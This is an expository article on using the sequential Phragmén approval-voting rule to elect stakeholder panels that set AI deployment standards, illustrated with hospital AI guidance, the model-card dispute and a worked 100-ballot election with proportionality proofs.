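# Sequential Phragmén voting as a way to select a stakeholder panel for AI deployment standards

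## Choosing a panel by approval ballot

Sequential Phragmén is a rule for electing a committee. Voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. The rule then fills the seats one at a time, and roughly speaking, voters who already have someone on the committee count for less in later rounds. The Swedish mathematician and actuary Lars Edvard Phragmén (1863–1937) proposed it in the 1890s for parliamentary elections. Many voting researchers did not know of it until recently, but *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), a survey by Martin Lackner and Piotr Skowron, places it among the most appealing rules of its type. Its main attraction is that a large enough group of voters who agree on candidates gets its proportional share of the seats, even if everyone else would rather it got none.

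That property looks useful for a body that writes rules on the use of AI, because the people affected disagree about what the rules should require. Whether sequential Phragmén would give them a representative panel depends partly on its arithmetic, but also on who can vote, who runs, and how the panel makes decisions.

### Deployment standards

A deployment standard is a written requirement for how organisations release and use an AI system, such as which tests it must pass, what its developer must disclose, or where nobody may use it. A recent American example is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance for hospitals published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, the country's main hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry. Its seven elements range from governance to staff training. Under the guidance,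 hospitals should ask a vendor how it tested a tool and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the setting where they will use it. They should then keep checking the tool in use, more often if it informs clinical decisions than if it handles paperwork. The guidance does not certify that any particular product works.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission followed up with a voluntary certification for hospitals that covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, reports that assessors in a separate radiology scheme will look at how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027. Voluntary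 standards can still have some force. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, point out that courts draw partly on reputable guidance to decide what reasonable care means, so a hospital that ignores the Joint Commission's document probably takes on some legal risk.

Governments set deployment standards too. Since January 2025, certified US health-record software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 pieces of information about that tool. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) lists many of them, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks. This kind of disclosure is usually called a model card, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. In October 2026 ONC, the US health department's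 health-technology office, issued a final rule that removes the requirement.

A stakeholder panel would itself make decisions about AI deployment standards. A stakeholder here is any person or organisation that the systems affect, with or without a commercial interest. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use the word in the same broad sense in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They distinguish several questions that people must settle before a system goes live, including whether to use AI for the purpose at all, which metrics to judge the system on, and what threshold it has to reach on each. Even after testing, people may disagree about whether the system reached those thresholds. For a sepsis alert, a panel might have to decide how many missed cases are too many, whether each hospital must run its own tests or can rely on the vendor's figures, and whether patients should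 hear about the alert.

### Why the choice of members matters

The dispute over model cards shows how far apart stakeholders can be. When ONC proposed dropping the cards in December 2025, officials argued that the cards significantly burdened developers without firm evidence of the promised benefits, and that developers outside the certification programme did not face those burdens. Physicians and hospitals objected. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, called the cards "the only enforceable transparency baseline" for AI in physicians' workflows, according to the trade outlet Healthcare Dive. The American Hospital Association warned that providers would know less about the design and testing of the tools they use.

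ONC removed 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reported that it still eliminated the model cards. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), lists reducing the burden on developers among its purposes. The EHR Association (2026), a group of health-record software companies, welcomed ONC's adoption of a number of its recommendations, though its statement does not mention the cards. Given the same evidence, a panel of developers could plausibly drop the cards while a panel of clinicians kept them.

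Consultation can also shift a standard in less visible ways. The Joint Commission at first considered laying down who should sit on a hospital's AI governance body, one of its executives recalls in Healthcare Dive's *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (2026). It ended up leaving that to each hospital, having asked healthcare organisations how much work the certification would mean for them. This was probably sensible. Palmieri and colleagues note that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that of the hospitals using AI only 44% had checked their models for bias on their own data. But the feedback came from the organisations that would carry the cost of a stricter rule. Patients, who carry the cost of errors, might have struck the balance elsewhere. (CHAI had worked with patient advocacy groups, among others, on the best practices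 behind the original guidance.)

The passage on telling patients and families about AI is similar. Hospitals should notify patients "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care, and should obtain consent "where and when relevant". Palmieri and colleagues find even this surprisingly strict, since physicians do not ask for consent to each device they use. A patient advocate could also object that the wording leaves a hospital free to stay silent. Clinicians have a further interest in the guidance, because a doctor facing a lawsuit could cite it to argue that the hospital was responsible. A small hospital that cannot afford to comply is in a difficult position.

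CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms for hospitals. Palmieri and colleagues report the objection that an industry-heavy coalition could entrench the dominant vendors and act as a de facto regulator.

### Approval ballots and the quota

Suppose a standards panel is elected by approval ballot. Each voter marks every candidate they accept, without ranking them. Let $n$ be the number of voters and $k$ the number of seats. Voter $i$'s ballot is the set $A_i$ of candidates they marked, and a voting rule uses the $n$ ballots to select a panel of exactly $k$ members.

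Judging whether a panel is proportional requires a measure of how many voters correspond to a seat. The natural answer is the Hare quota, $n/k$. With 100 voters and five seats it is 20, so a group of 40 like-minded voters has a claim to two seats. The Droop quota is smaller, at just over $n/(k+1)$. Here that is just over 16.7, so a group needs 17 voters to claim a seat. This is the smallest group size that can never produce more claims than there are seats, because six separate groups of 17 would need 102 voters. The Droop quota is more demanding because it is harder for a rule to satisfy every group of 17 than every group of 20.

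### An election with 100 ballots

The following election is fictional, with numbers small enough to check by hand. Eight candidates stand for five seats, and the voters fall into three groups that have no candidate in common.

| Voters | Ballots | Candidates they approve | Hare quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and deployers | 55 | D1, D2, D3, D4, D5 | 2.75 |
| Workers' representatives | 25 | W1, W2 | 1.25 |
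| Patient advocates | 20 | P1 | 1 |

The simplest way to count these ballots is to seat the five candidates with the most approvals. D1 to D5 have 55 each, W1 and W2 have 25 each, and P1 has 20. The developers and deployers therefore take every seat, and 45 voters approved nobody on the panel. The three groups would have claims to two, one and one seats by whole Hare quotas, with the fifth seat left over, and to three, one and one by Droop quotas.

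The workers and patient advocates could not win a seat even by uniting behind a common slate, since 45 approvals still lose to 55. The winning bloc also does not need a majority. If it had only 26 ballots, and the other 74 were split into separate groups of 25, 25 and 24, it would still take all five seats.

Seating the candidates with the most approvals maximises the number of panel members each voter approves, summed over all voters. The panel of five D candidates scores 55 × 5 = 275, while three D candidates with W1 and P1 score 165 + 25 + 20 = 210. The plain count also favours candidates who appeal across groups. A hospital safety officer approved by 20 of the developers and deployers and all 45 of the others would have 65 approvals and come first. If the voters agreed on what the panel was for and differed only over who was most competent, seating the most approved candidates would be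 a reasonable way to pool their judgement. The method becomes a problem when approvals follow group lines and the groups want different things from the standard.

Real stakeholders would probably overlap more than these do. The hospitals, which deploy the tools, sided with the physicians on model cards, so treating developers and deployers as a single bloc is a simplification. But a milder version of the same failure would still occur with a fair amount of overlap, as long as one group was large enough and had enough candidates of its own.

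The same problem arises in training language models. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Peters gives the example of human raters who judge a model's answers, 60% of whom dislike emojis while 40% enjoy them. If the majority decides each answer separately, every combined judgement goes against emojis. A proportional method, which keeps track of how each rater fared on earlier answers, would favour emojis about 40% of the time. Peters allows that majority-style rules might do better where the aim is factual accuracy, which fits the distinction between pooling judgements and dividing influence.

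The question is whether a proportional rule, particularly sequential Phragmén, would fix the result of the 100-ballot election, and whether its assumptions would hold for a real AI standards body. Sequential Phragmén starts from fixed lists of voters and candidates, and it treats the ballots as honest. It allocates seats, which matter only if they bring influence over the standard.

### Existing proposals

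No one appears to have proposed or used sequential Phragmén to choose the members of an AI governance panel, so the question is hypothetical. In related technical work, Peters suggests Phragmén's rule for merging the outputs of several language models word by word. He also suggests proportional methods more generally for combining raters' feedback and for "virtual democracy", in which software models of people's preferences vote on their behalf. In each case the rule would choose a series of outputs or decisions rather than the members of a panel.

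In *Selecting Representative Bodies*, Revel, Boehmer and colleagues (2023) treat the choice of members as a problem for voting theory. They say researchers lack a common framework for comparing selection methods, and they sketch one that covers methods including ordinary plurality elections, vote delegation and random selection. They do not apply it to AI governance, but they mention that some blockchains elect the operators who validate transactions, and that the network's security depends on how representative those operators are.

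Writers on AI governance, by contrast, want representative bodies but say little about how to fill them. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" but gives no voting rule for choosing it. *The Last Vote* (2025), a framework for involving stakeholders in the governance of language models, acknowledges that its methods for identifying community representatives and giving them legitimacy are unclear. *Democratising AI* (2023) mentions earlier proposals for small multistakeholder boards that would review decisions to release a model, and notes that participants in participatory governance are generally self-selected, which gives them a weak claim to speak for others. An election would partly answer that objection, provided the right people could vote.

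In the closest work, Bachmann and colleagues treat control of AI as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. They find such decisions at every stage from data collection to the behaviour of the finished system. For deployment, they suggest that stakeholders choose a small set of metrics by multi-winner voting, which is formally the same task as electing a panel, with metrics as the candidates. They suggest setting the numerical thresholds by procedures based on the median, which limit the influence of extreme or tactical votes. They know of no earlier work on choosing metrics and thresholds together.

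On this approach, the affected people could vote on the content of a standard directly. The argument for using a panel is expertise, since few patients can say which error metric suits a sepsis alert. Bachmann and colleagues accept that advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators with technical knowledge might represent the public instead. They leave open how to identify the stakeholders and how much weight each should have, but their formal model of a deployed system excludes the company that controls it, because that company already decides what the system does. Applying this exclusion to the 100-ballot election would shrink the bloc of 55.

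## How the sequential Phragmén rule fills the seats

According to Janson's *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016), Phragmén first described the rule in a short note in French in 1894 and returned to it in three more works by 1899. He wanted proportional results from the kind of ballot already used in Swedish cities with several seats, where voters named the people they wanted and parties had no formal role.

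### Load and money

In the 1899 version, each elected candidate creates one unit of load, which the voters who approved that candidate share. A voter's load never goes down. For each open seat, the rule calculates how heavily loaded each remaining candidate's supporters would be if that candidate won. The candidate with the lowest figure gets the seat.

The rule divides each new unit so that all the winner's supporters end up with the same load. Those who have carried little so far take on more of the new unit than those who already have someone on the panel. Let $N_c$ be the set of voters who approve candidate $c$, and let $x_i$ be the present load of voter $i$. The candidate's score is then

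$$s_c = \frac{1 + \sum_{i \in N_c} x_i}{|N_c|}$$

A candidate's score, $s_c$, is one unit of new load plus the total load its supporters already carry, divided by the number of supporters. The candidate with the lowest score wins the seat. Each of the winner's supporters then carries a load of $s_c$, and all other voters' loads stay the same. Brill, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *Phragmén's Voting Methods and Justified Representation*, show that this division of the load keeps the highest load on any voter as low as possible in that round. No voter carries any load before the first seat is filled, so the first winner is the candidate with the most approvals.

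The rule can be described equivalently in terms of money. Every voter starts with no money and earns at the same constant rate, so each has earned $t$ by time $t$. As soon as the supporters of an unelected candidate together hold one unit, they spend it to elect that candidate. Their balances drop to zero, and all other voters keep their savings.

A voter's load $x_i$ is the amount they have spent so far. By time $t$, the supporters of $c$ have together earned $|N_c|\,t$ and spent $\sum_{i \in N_c} x_i$. They can afford $c$ once the difference reaches one unit, which happens at $t = s_c$. Choosing the candidate with the lowest score $s_c$ therefore means choosing the one who becomes affordable first.

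A ballot counts in full for every unelected candidate on it, so a voter who approves five people has as much say over each of them as a voter who approves one. Janson notes that adding names to a ballot changes nothing unless one of the added candidates wins.

### The 100-ballot election, seat by seat

The three groups in the invented election have 55, 25 and 20 voters. Candidates from the same group have the same supporters, so their scores are the same. In the table, the lower-numbered candidate wins these ties.

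| Seat | Next D candidate | Next W candidate | P1 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.050 | D1 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.050 | D2 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 0.050 | W1 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.080 | 0.050 | P1 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.080 | – | D3 |

D1 wins the first seat because 55 voters can share the unit of load, at 1/55 or 0.018 each. Electing D2 doubles their load to 0.036, which is still less than the 0.040 that W1 would give each workers' representative. A third D candidate would raise the load to 0.055, so the next two seats go to W1 at 0.040 and P1 at 0.050. D3 takes the last seat, since W2 would raise the workers' representatives' load to 0.080.

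The total load is five, one unit for each member:

$$55 \times \tfrac{3}{55} + 25 \times \tfrac{1}{25} + 20 \times \tfrac{1}{20} = 3 + 1 + 1 = 5$$

The developers and deployers now get three seats instead of all five, and the other two groups get one each. These totals match the number of Droop quotas each group fills.

The accounts also show why W2 lost. When D3 wins, each workers' representative has earned 0.055 and spent 0.040 on W1. Together, the 25 of them have about 0.36 of the one unit that W2 costs. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) proposes using accounts of this kind to explain or audit a committee chosen by any method. Each voter gets a budget, which may differ between voters, and spends it on members they approve, with each member costing one unit in total. The supporters of a losing candidate must not have more than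 one unit left between them. Large differences between the budgets would indicate that some voters had more influence than others.

The groups in this election have no candidate in common, which keeps the arithmetic simple but doesn't show how the rule handles overlapping support, which is harder. Suppose the hospital safety officer mentioned earlier also stands, with the same 65 approvals, 20 of them from developers and deployers. The officer wins the first seat, giving each of those 65 voters a load of 1/65, or 0.015. D1 wins the next seat, but its supporters don't share the added load equally. Each of the 35 who did not approve the officer takes on 0.024, while each of the 20 who did takes on only 0.008, which brings all 55 to the same total load. D2 and W1 win the seats after that.

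D3 wins the fifth seat with a score of 0.060, lower than P1's 0.065, so the patient advocates lose their own candidate. Their share of the load from the officer's election was only about 0.31 of a unit, but without it P1 would have scored 0.050 and won. They do approve of the officer, but an approval ballot gave them no way to express whether the officer was an adequate substitute for P1.

### Party lists and the D'Hondt method

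If every voter approves exactly one party's list, and no candidate is on two lists, sequential Phragmén gives each party the same number of seats as the D'Hondt method, a common way of dividing parliamentary seats between parties. D'Hondt gives each seat in turn to the party with the highest $v/(m+1)$, where $v$ is the party's number of votes and $m$ is the number of seats it already has.

Under sequential Phragmén, the same party's voters carry a total load of $m$, because nobody else shares the cost of their members. Their next candidate therefore has a score of $(m+1)/v$. This is the D'Hondt figure turned upside down, so the lowest score always belongs to the party with the highest D'Hondt figure. For the five seats above, the D'Hondt figures are 55, 27.5, 25, 20 and 18.3. (The lists also have to be long enough. The patient advocates have only one candidate, but D'Hondt would not give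 them a second seat until the ninth.)

Phragmén regarded his rule as a generalisation of D'Hondt's to voters who pick people from several lists or from none. Janson notes that D'Hondt slightly favours larger parties, and Phragmén's rule inherits this weakness. Here the developers and deployers get 60% of the seats with 55% of the ballots.

### Weights, ties and computing time

The organisers of an election might not want every ballot to count equally. If voter $i$ has weight $w_i$, the score becomes

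$$s_c = \frac{1 + \sum_{i \in N_c} w_i x_i}{\sum_{i \in N_c} w_i}$$

where $x_i$ is now the load per unit of weight. Suppose each developer or deployer counts as 0.6 of a voter, so that the 55 ballots weigh as much as 33. The winners are then D1 at 0.030, W1 at 0.040, P1 at 0.050, D2 at 0.061 and W2 at 0.080. Any weight below about 0.68 moves the fifth seat from D3 to W2, so whoever sets the weights can determine the outcome before anyone votes. There is an unattractive precedent. In Swedish local elections from 1909 to 1918, which used a rival rule, a voter had between one and 40 votes depending on income.

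Only the groups' relative sizes affect the result, so a thousand voters divided into groups of 550, 250 and 200 would elect the same panel.

Ties are unavoidable when voters approve whole lists. Any three of the five D candidates and either W candidate could have won, so there were 20 possible panels with the same split of three, one and one. In his 1894 note, Phragmén settled a tie by the tied candidates' order in the previous round, or by lot if they had been level from the start. He seems to have dropped the previous-round comparison later. Drawing lots is the usual solution, but Brill and colleagues assume a fixed order of candidates instead.

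The way a tie is drawn can affect a group's chance of winning a seat. Suppose there were only four seats and the groups had 54, 28 and 18 voters. D1, W1 and D2 would win the first three, and then P1 would tie with D3, D4 and D5 at 0.056. A draw among the four names would give the patient advocates a one in four chance, while a draw between the two groups would give them one in two. Janson points out that drawing among names favours parties with more candidates. Drawing and publishing a complete order of candidates before the vote would be sensible, but it would not by itself remove this advantage.

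*Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting* (Janeczko and Faliszewski, 2023) found that ties are frequent in elections of moderate size, in both synthetic and real data. Finding one winning panel is easy, but checking whether breaking ties differently would have produced another is coNP-complete, so no method of checking is fast on every large election unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The paper gives an algorithm that is practical when the committee is small, as a standards panel would be.

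The count is fast. Each round adds up the supporters' loads for every remaining candidate, so the work grows roughly with seats × candidates × voters. That is about 4,000 steps for the invented election and 30 million for a panel of 15 with 200 candidates and 10,000 voters, which a laptop can do in seconds. Exact fractions take longer because their denominators can grow with every seat, but Brill and colleagues prove that the running time remains polynomial. Counting by hand is realistic only in simple cases. Swedish law, which retains a version of the rule for ranked ballots, still prescribes calculations to two decimal places, a level of precision that was reasonable in 1921. Anyone with the ballots could check a panel election using the public Python code that accompanies *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*.

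An organiser also needs to decide how to handle seats left over when nobody approves any of the remaining candidates. Under the definition in *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026), the remaining candidates fill these seats in the tie-breaking order. For a standards panel, leaving the seats empty seems better.

### Extra seats and vacancies

Suppose the organisers decide after the count that the panel needs a sixth member. D4 has a lower score than W2 (0.073 against 0.080), so D4 joins the five existing members. Adding a seat under sequential Phragmén never removes a member, because the earlier rounds are the same however many seats follow. Voting theorists call this property committee monotonicity. Continuing until every candidate is seated produces a complete ranking, here D1, D2, W1, P1, D3, D4, W2, D5.

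*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* gives the example of an employer who does not yet know how many people to hire and needs to know whom to take first, second and third. A standards body with an uncertain budget is in a similar position. Committee monotonicity probably has a drawback, since rules with this property are typically less proportional than others, although the book says that a formal proof of this is missing. Thorvald Thiele, a Danish astronomer who answered Phragmén's proposal with rules of his own in 1895, worried that members elected first might consider themselves superior to their colleagues. He had his own seat-by-seat method in mind, but the concern applies equally to Phragmén's. A panel could avoid most of this problem by publishing its members' names in alphabetical order.

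The ranking works poorly as a reserve list for filling vacancies. If W1 resigned, the next person on the list would be D4. The developers and deployers would then hold four of the five seats, and the 25 workers' representatives would have nobody, even though W2 was willing to serve. This happens because the ranking gives the best next member for a panel that still includes W1. It still counts the load that the workers' representatives took on when W1 was elected, although they no longer have a seat in return.

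Rerunning the count without W1 gives the third seat to W2 at 0.040 and keeps the other four members. But when ballots overlap, removing one candidate can change who wins later seats, so a full rerun could unseat a current member. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), which concerns a different system, proposes a recount for vacant district seats in which current winners keep their places and the ballots determine only the replacement. A version for sequential Phragmén could recalculate the loads from the remaining members, in the order they won, and then give the empty seat to the candidate with the lowest score. This would also choose W2. If P1 resigned, neither method would give the patient advocates another member they approved, because they approved only P1.

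Replacing several members in stages can be harder. *Reconfiguring Proportional Committees* (Dong, Frank and colleagues, 2025) studies whether one proportional committee can be turned into another by replacing one member at a time, while keeping every committee along the way proportional. It uses a weak standard, which requires only that in every group of at least $n/k$ voters who all approve the same candidate, at least one voter approves of a committee member. Even under this standard, some pairs of committees have no such path between them. A path always exists if the committees in between only have to meet the standard to within a factor of two. A panel with staggered terms might therefore have to accept somewhat worse representation during a changeover.

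### Choosing all the seats at once

Sequential Phragmén never revises an earlier choice, so the final loads may be less even than they could have been. Phragmén's 1896 paper also discusses choosing the whole committee at once. Brill and colleagues study two versions of this idea. Leximax-Phragmén makes the highest load on any voter as low as possible, then the second highest, and so on. Var-Phragmén minimises the variance of the loads. Both are NP-hard to compute, so no method is fast on every large election unless P = NP.

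This matters less for a small panel, because a computer could check all 56 ways to fill five seats from eight candidates. But the number of possible panels grows quickly, and Thiele calculated that 30 candidates for ten seats give more than 30 million.

Neither version is committee monotonic. In an example from Brill and colleagues, two voters approve only $a$, three approve $a$ and $c$, three approve $b$ and $c$, and two approve only $b$. Both versions elect $c$ if there is one seat and $\{a, b\}$ if there are two, so $c$ loses its seat when the panel grows. The advantage of $\{a, b\}$ is that all ten voters get someone they approve. Sequential Phragmén would keep $c$ and add $a$ or $b$, leaving two voters with nobody they approve.

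Making the loads perfectly even can also mean leaving out a widely approved candidate. In one of Janson's examples, 100 voters approve $A$ and $B$, another 100 approve $A$ and $C$, one approves only $B$ and one only $C$. With two seats, both versions elect $B$ and $C$, since every voter then carries the same load. This excludes $A$, whom 200 of the 202 voters approve. Sequential Phragmén elects $A$ first. For a body that needs members with broad support, the sequential result seems clearly better.

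In the 100-ballot election, all three rules give the same split of three, one and one. They differ on the sixth seat, which goes to D4 under sequential Phragmén and leximax-Phragmén and to W2 under var-Phragmén. The var-Phragmén split of three, two and one is arguably closer to the shares of the vote than four, one and one. But var-Phragmén can deny a large group seats that sequential Phragmén guarantees it. In a six-seat example from Brill and colleagues, 67 of 100 voters agree on four candidates, but var-Phragmén elects only three of them.

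## What proportional justified representation guarantees

Sequential Phragmén gave each group in the 100-ballot election roughly its share of the seats. But when ballots overlap, voters don't divide into clear groups, and a fair share is less clear. Voting theorists therefore set a minimum level of representation for any group that is large enough and whose members agree on enough candidates. Sequential Phragmén always meets one such minimum, proportional justified representation (PJR), regardless of how voters outside the group vote.

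### Three versions of the guarantee

Aziz (2018), in *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond*, sets out three conditions on a panel $W$ with $k$ members. They apply to any $\ell$-cohesive group $X$, meaning a group that has at least $\ell$ Hare quotas of voters ($|X| \ge \ell n/k$) and whose members all approve the same $\ell$ or more candidates.

- **Justified representation (JR)** covers only $\ell = 1$. At least one voter in the group must approve at least one panel member.
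- **PJR** covers every $\ell$. The panel must have at least $\ell$ members whom someone in the group approves: $|W \cap \bigcup_{i \in X} A_i| \ge \ell$.
- **Extended justified representation (EJR)** also covers every $\ell$, but a single voter $i$ in the group must approve $\ell$ members: $|W \cap A_i| \ge \ell$.

A panel that satisfies EJR also satisfies PJR, and one that satisfies PJR also satisfies JR. For $\ell = 1$, the three conditions are the same.

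In the invented election, a Hare quota is 20 voters. The plain count elected D1 to D5, and that panel fails all three conditions because the 25 workers' representatives all approve W1 and approve nobody on the panel. The same is true of the 20 patient advocates and P1. The panel that sequential Phragmén elected (D1, D2, D3, W1 and P1) passes all three. The 55 developers and deployers contain two whole quotas and approve three members each, while everyone else approves the one member their group is entitled to.

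Of the 56 possible panels, 30 satisfy PJR, and the same 30 satisfy JR and EJR. A D candidate has the fifth seat in 20 of them, and W2 has it in the other 10.

If the patient advocates had two more candidates, P2 and P3, a panel could satisfy JR but fail PJR. A panel of D1, W1, P1, P2 and P3 would satisfy JR because every voter approves at least one member. It would fail PJR because the developers and deployers would have one seat instead of at least two.

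### Why the rule satisfies PJR

Brill and colleagues prove that sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR by showing that if it underrepresented a group, the voters' loads would not sum to the required total. Their proof covers every group with more than $\ell n/(k+1)$ voters, including some too small to qualify under the definition above.

Suppose $X$ is a group of this size whose members all approve the same $\ell$ candidates. Suppose also that the panel has at most $\ell - 1$ members whom anyone in $X$ approves.

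1. At least one of the shared candidates, $c$, must have lost. Everyone in $X$ approves all the shared candidates, so at most $\ell - 1$ of them can be on the panel.
2. The group carries little load. Voters take on load only for members they approve, and each member creates one unit, so $X$ as a whole carries at most $\ell - 1$.
3. That would have made $c$ cheap in the last round. If the voters in $X$ had shared the cost of $c$ among themselves, each would have ended up with a load of at most
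$$\frac{1 + (\ell - 1)}{|X|} = \frac{\ell}{|X|} < \frac{k+1}{n}.$$
Any other supporters of $c$ could only have lowered this figure, because the rule spreads the load as evenly as it can.
4. The rule chose somebody else in that round, so the winner's score was no higher than that of $c$. Winning scores never fall from one round to the next, and no voter carries more than the latest winning score. Every voter's final load is therefore below $(k+1)/n$.
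5. Now add up the loads. The group carries at most $\ell - 1$. There are fewer than $n(k+1-\ell)/(k+1)$ voters outside it, each with a load below $(k+1)/n$, so together they carry less than $k + 1 - \ell$. The total is less than $k$. But $k$ members create exactly $k$ units of load, so the rule cannot have underserved the group.

For example, suppose that 17 of 100 voters agree on a candidate but get none of the five seats. Electing their candidate would have given each of them a load of 1/17, or about 0.0588. The method always picks the candidate that keeps the highest load lowest, so no voter's load can be above that figure. The other 83 voters could then carry at most 83 × 0.0588 = 4.88 units of load, but electing five members creates five units. This is a contradiction, so the 17 voters must get at least one seat.

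The argument does not hold for a group of 16 voters, which can end up with no seat. Electing its candidate would give each member a load of 1/16, or 0.0625. If the other 84 voters all approve the same five candidates, they can fill every seat with a final load of only 5/84, or about 0.0595, each.

### How large a group has to be

The proof shows that sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR with the Droop quota in place of the Hare quota. No rule could guarantee a seat to every group of exactly $n/(k+1)$ voters, because $k+1$ separate groups of that size might each want a different candidate and there are only $k$ seats.

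| Seats | Hare quota, share of voters | Share that secures one seat | Smallest such group among 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | more than 16.7% | 167 |
| 12 | 8.3% | more than 7.7% | 77 |
| 20 | 5% | more than 4.8% | 48 |
| 40 | 2.5% | more than 2.4% | 25 |

These are shares of the people who vote, and a group's share includes only voters who agree on a candidate. To be sure of $\ell$ seats, a group needs $\ell$ times the share in the third column and $\ell$ candidates in common. To guarantee a seat to every group with 5% of the voters and a candidate in common, an organiser needs a panel of at least 20.

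The choice of quota matters most for small panels. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, note that with one seat, the Hare version of JR applies only if every voter approves the same candidate, while the Droop version applies once a majority does. They also find that several other rules must be modified to meet the Droop versions of these conditions. Sequential Phragmén meets the Droop version of PJR without modification.

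In the invented election, the Droop version determines which group gets the fifth seat. The developers and deployers have more than 50 voters, which is three Droop quotas. This rules out the ten panels with both W candidates and leaves only the 20 with three D candidates.

The Droop version can also rule out much worse panels. Becker and Frank (2025), in *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting*, give an example with ten voters and two seats in which a committee satisfies JR even though eight voters approve nobody on it. The eight form two groups of four, each one voter short of the Hare quota of five. Both groups exceed the Droop threshold of 3.3 voters, so sequential Phragmén could not elect this committee.

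In another of Becker and Frank's examples, a company has four offices with five staff each, and they elect three representatives. All staff approve their own office's candidate. The manager, salesperson and engineer at each office also approve a candidate for their role. Sequential Phragmén would elect three of the office candidates, leaving a quarter of the staff with no representative. The fourth office has no guarantee because its five voters are exactly $n/(k+1)$, and a group must be larger than that to qualify. Becker and Frank would prefer to elect the three role candidates, so that no office goes wholly unrepresented. This is debatable, as eight people would then have no representative instead of five.

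More generally, they suggest looking for the lowest quota that some committee can meet in each election. In their experiments, this quota was often far below $n/(k+1)$, but finding it is NP-hard.

### Who in the group gets a representative

PJR counts the panel members whom anyone in the group approves, so a panel can satisfy it even if most of the group approves none of its members. Suppose that 80 developers and 20 patient advocates elect five members. All the developers approve D1 to D5, all the advocates approve P1, and five of the advocates also approve D1 to D5. Each D candidate then has 85 supporters, and D5 wins the last seat because its score of 0.059 is lower than P1's 0.062. The panel satisfies PJR because five of the advocates approve its members, although the other 15 approve none of them.

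At most $n/(k+1)$ voters can all approve the same losing candidate and have nobody they approve on the panel. A larger group would be entitled to a seat. With 100 voters and five seats, the limit is 16 voters.

A group with a claim to $\ell$ seats can also lose out if different people in the group approve each of its $\ell$ representatives on the panel. Extended justified representation (EJR) prevents this by requiring that at least one voter in the group approve $\ell$ panel members. Sequential Phragmén does not satisfy EJR, as Brill and colleagues show with an election for 12 seats.

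| Voters | Candidates they approve |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c1 |
| 2 | a, b, c2 |
| 6 | c1 to c12 |
| 5 | c2 to c12 |
| 9 | c3 to c12 |

With 24 voters and 12 seats, a Hare quota is two voters. The four voters in the top two rows make up two quotas, and they all approve a and b. EJR therefore requires at least one of them to approve at least two panel members. The rule elects c1 to c12, and each of the four approves only one of these.

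| Round | Winner | Winning score | Score of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | c3, c4, c5, c6 | 0.050 to 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 5 | c2 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| 6–7 | c7, c8 | 0.275, 0.325 | 0.373 |
| 8 | c1 | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 9–12 | c9, c10, c11, c12 | 0.388 to 0.538 | 0.558 |

Candidate a comes within 0.004 of winning a seat in round 5. But c2 wins, and two of a's four supporters take on a share of the load, which makes a harder to elect. The same thing happens to the other two in round 8, when c1 wins. By the end, the four voters have used 1.23 units on two members whom many others also support. They have 0.92 units left, just short of the 1 unit needed to elect a.

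The panel satisfies PJR because it has two members, c1 and c2, who are each approved by at least one voter in the group. Whether the four voters have a serious grievance depends on how well c1 and c2 would speak for them, which the ballots don't show.

Brill and colleagues suspect that failures like this are rare, since it took an intricate example to produce one. They also cite experiments in which committees that satisfied JR very often satisfied EJR too. This is only moderately reassuring, because Brill and Peters (2023), in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*, note that large cohesive groups were uncommon in the same experiments, so EJR seldom applied. They also note that even a randomly chosen committee had a fair chance of satisfying EJR.

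EJR can also rule out a panel that is arguably better for a body that has to be acceptable to everyone affected. In another example from Brill and colleagues, eight voters fill four seats. Candidates a, b, c and d each have two supporters, and no voter approves more than one of them. One supporter of each also approves e and f. The panel of a, b, c and d gives every voter exactly one member they approve. EJR rules it out because the four voters who agree on e and f make up two quotas, and none of them approves two of its members. Sequential Phragmén elects e, f, a and b, which satisfies EJR but leaves two voters with no member they approve. PJR allows either panel.

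### Groups that agree on a single candidate

PJR is also fragile because one missing approval can reduce the number of seats it guarantees a group. Suppose that in an election for five seats, 34 of 100 voters approve a nurse, and 33 of them also approve an engineer. Under the Droop quota, 34 voters are just enough for two seats. If the last voter had also approved the engineer, PJR would entitle the group to two panel members. Without that approval, the group agrees on only one candidate, and PJR is satisfied even if the engineer is the only panel member any of them approves.

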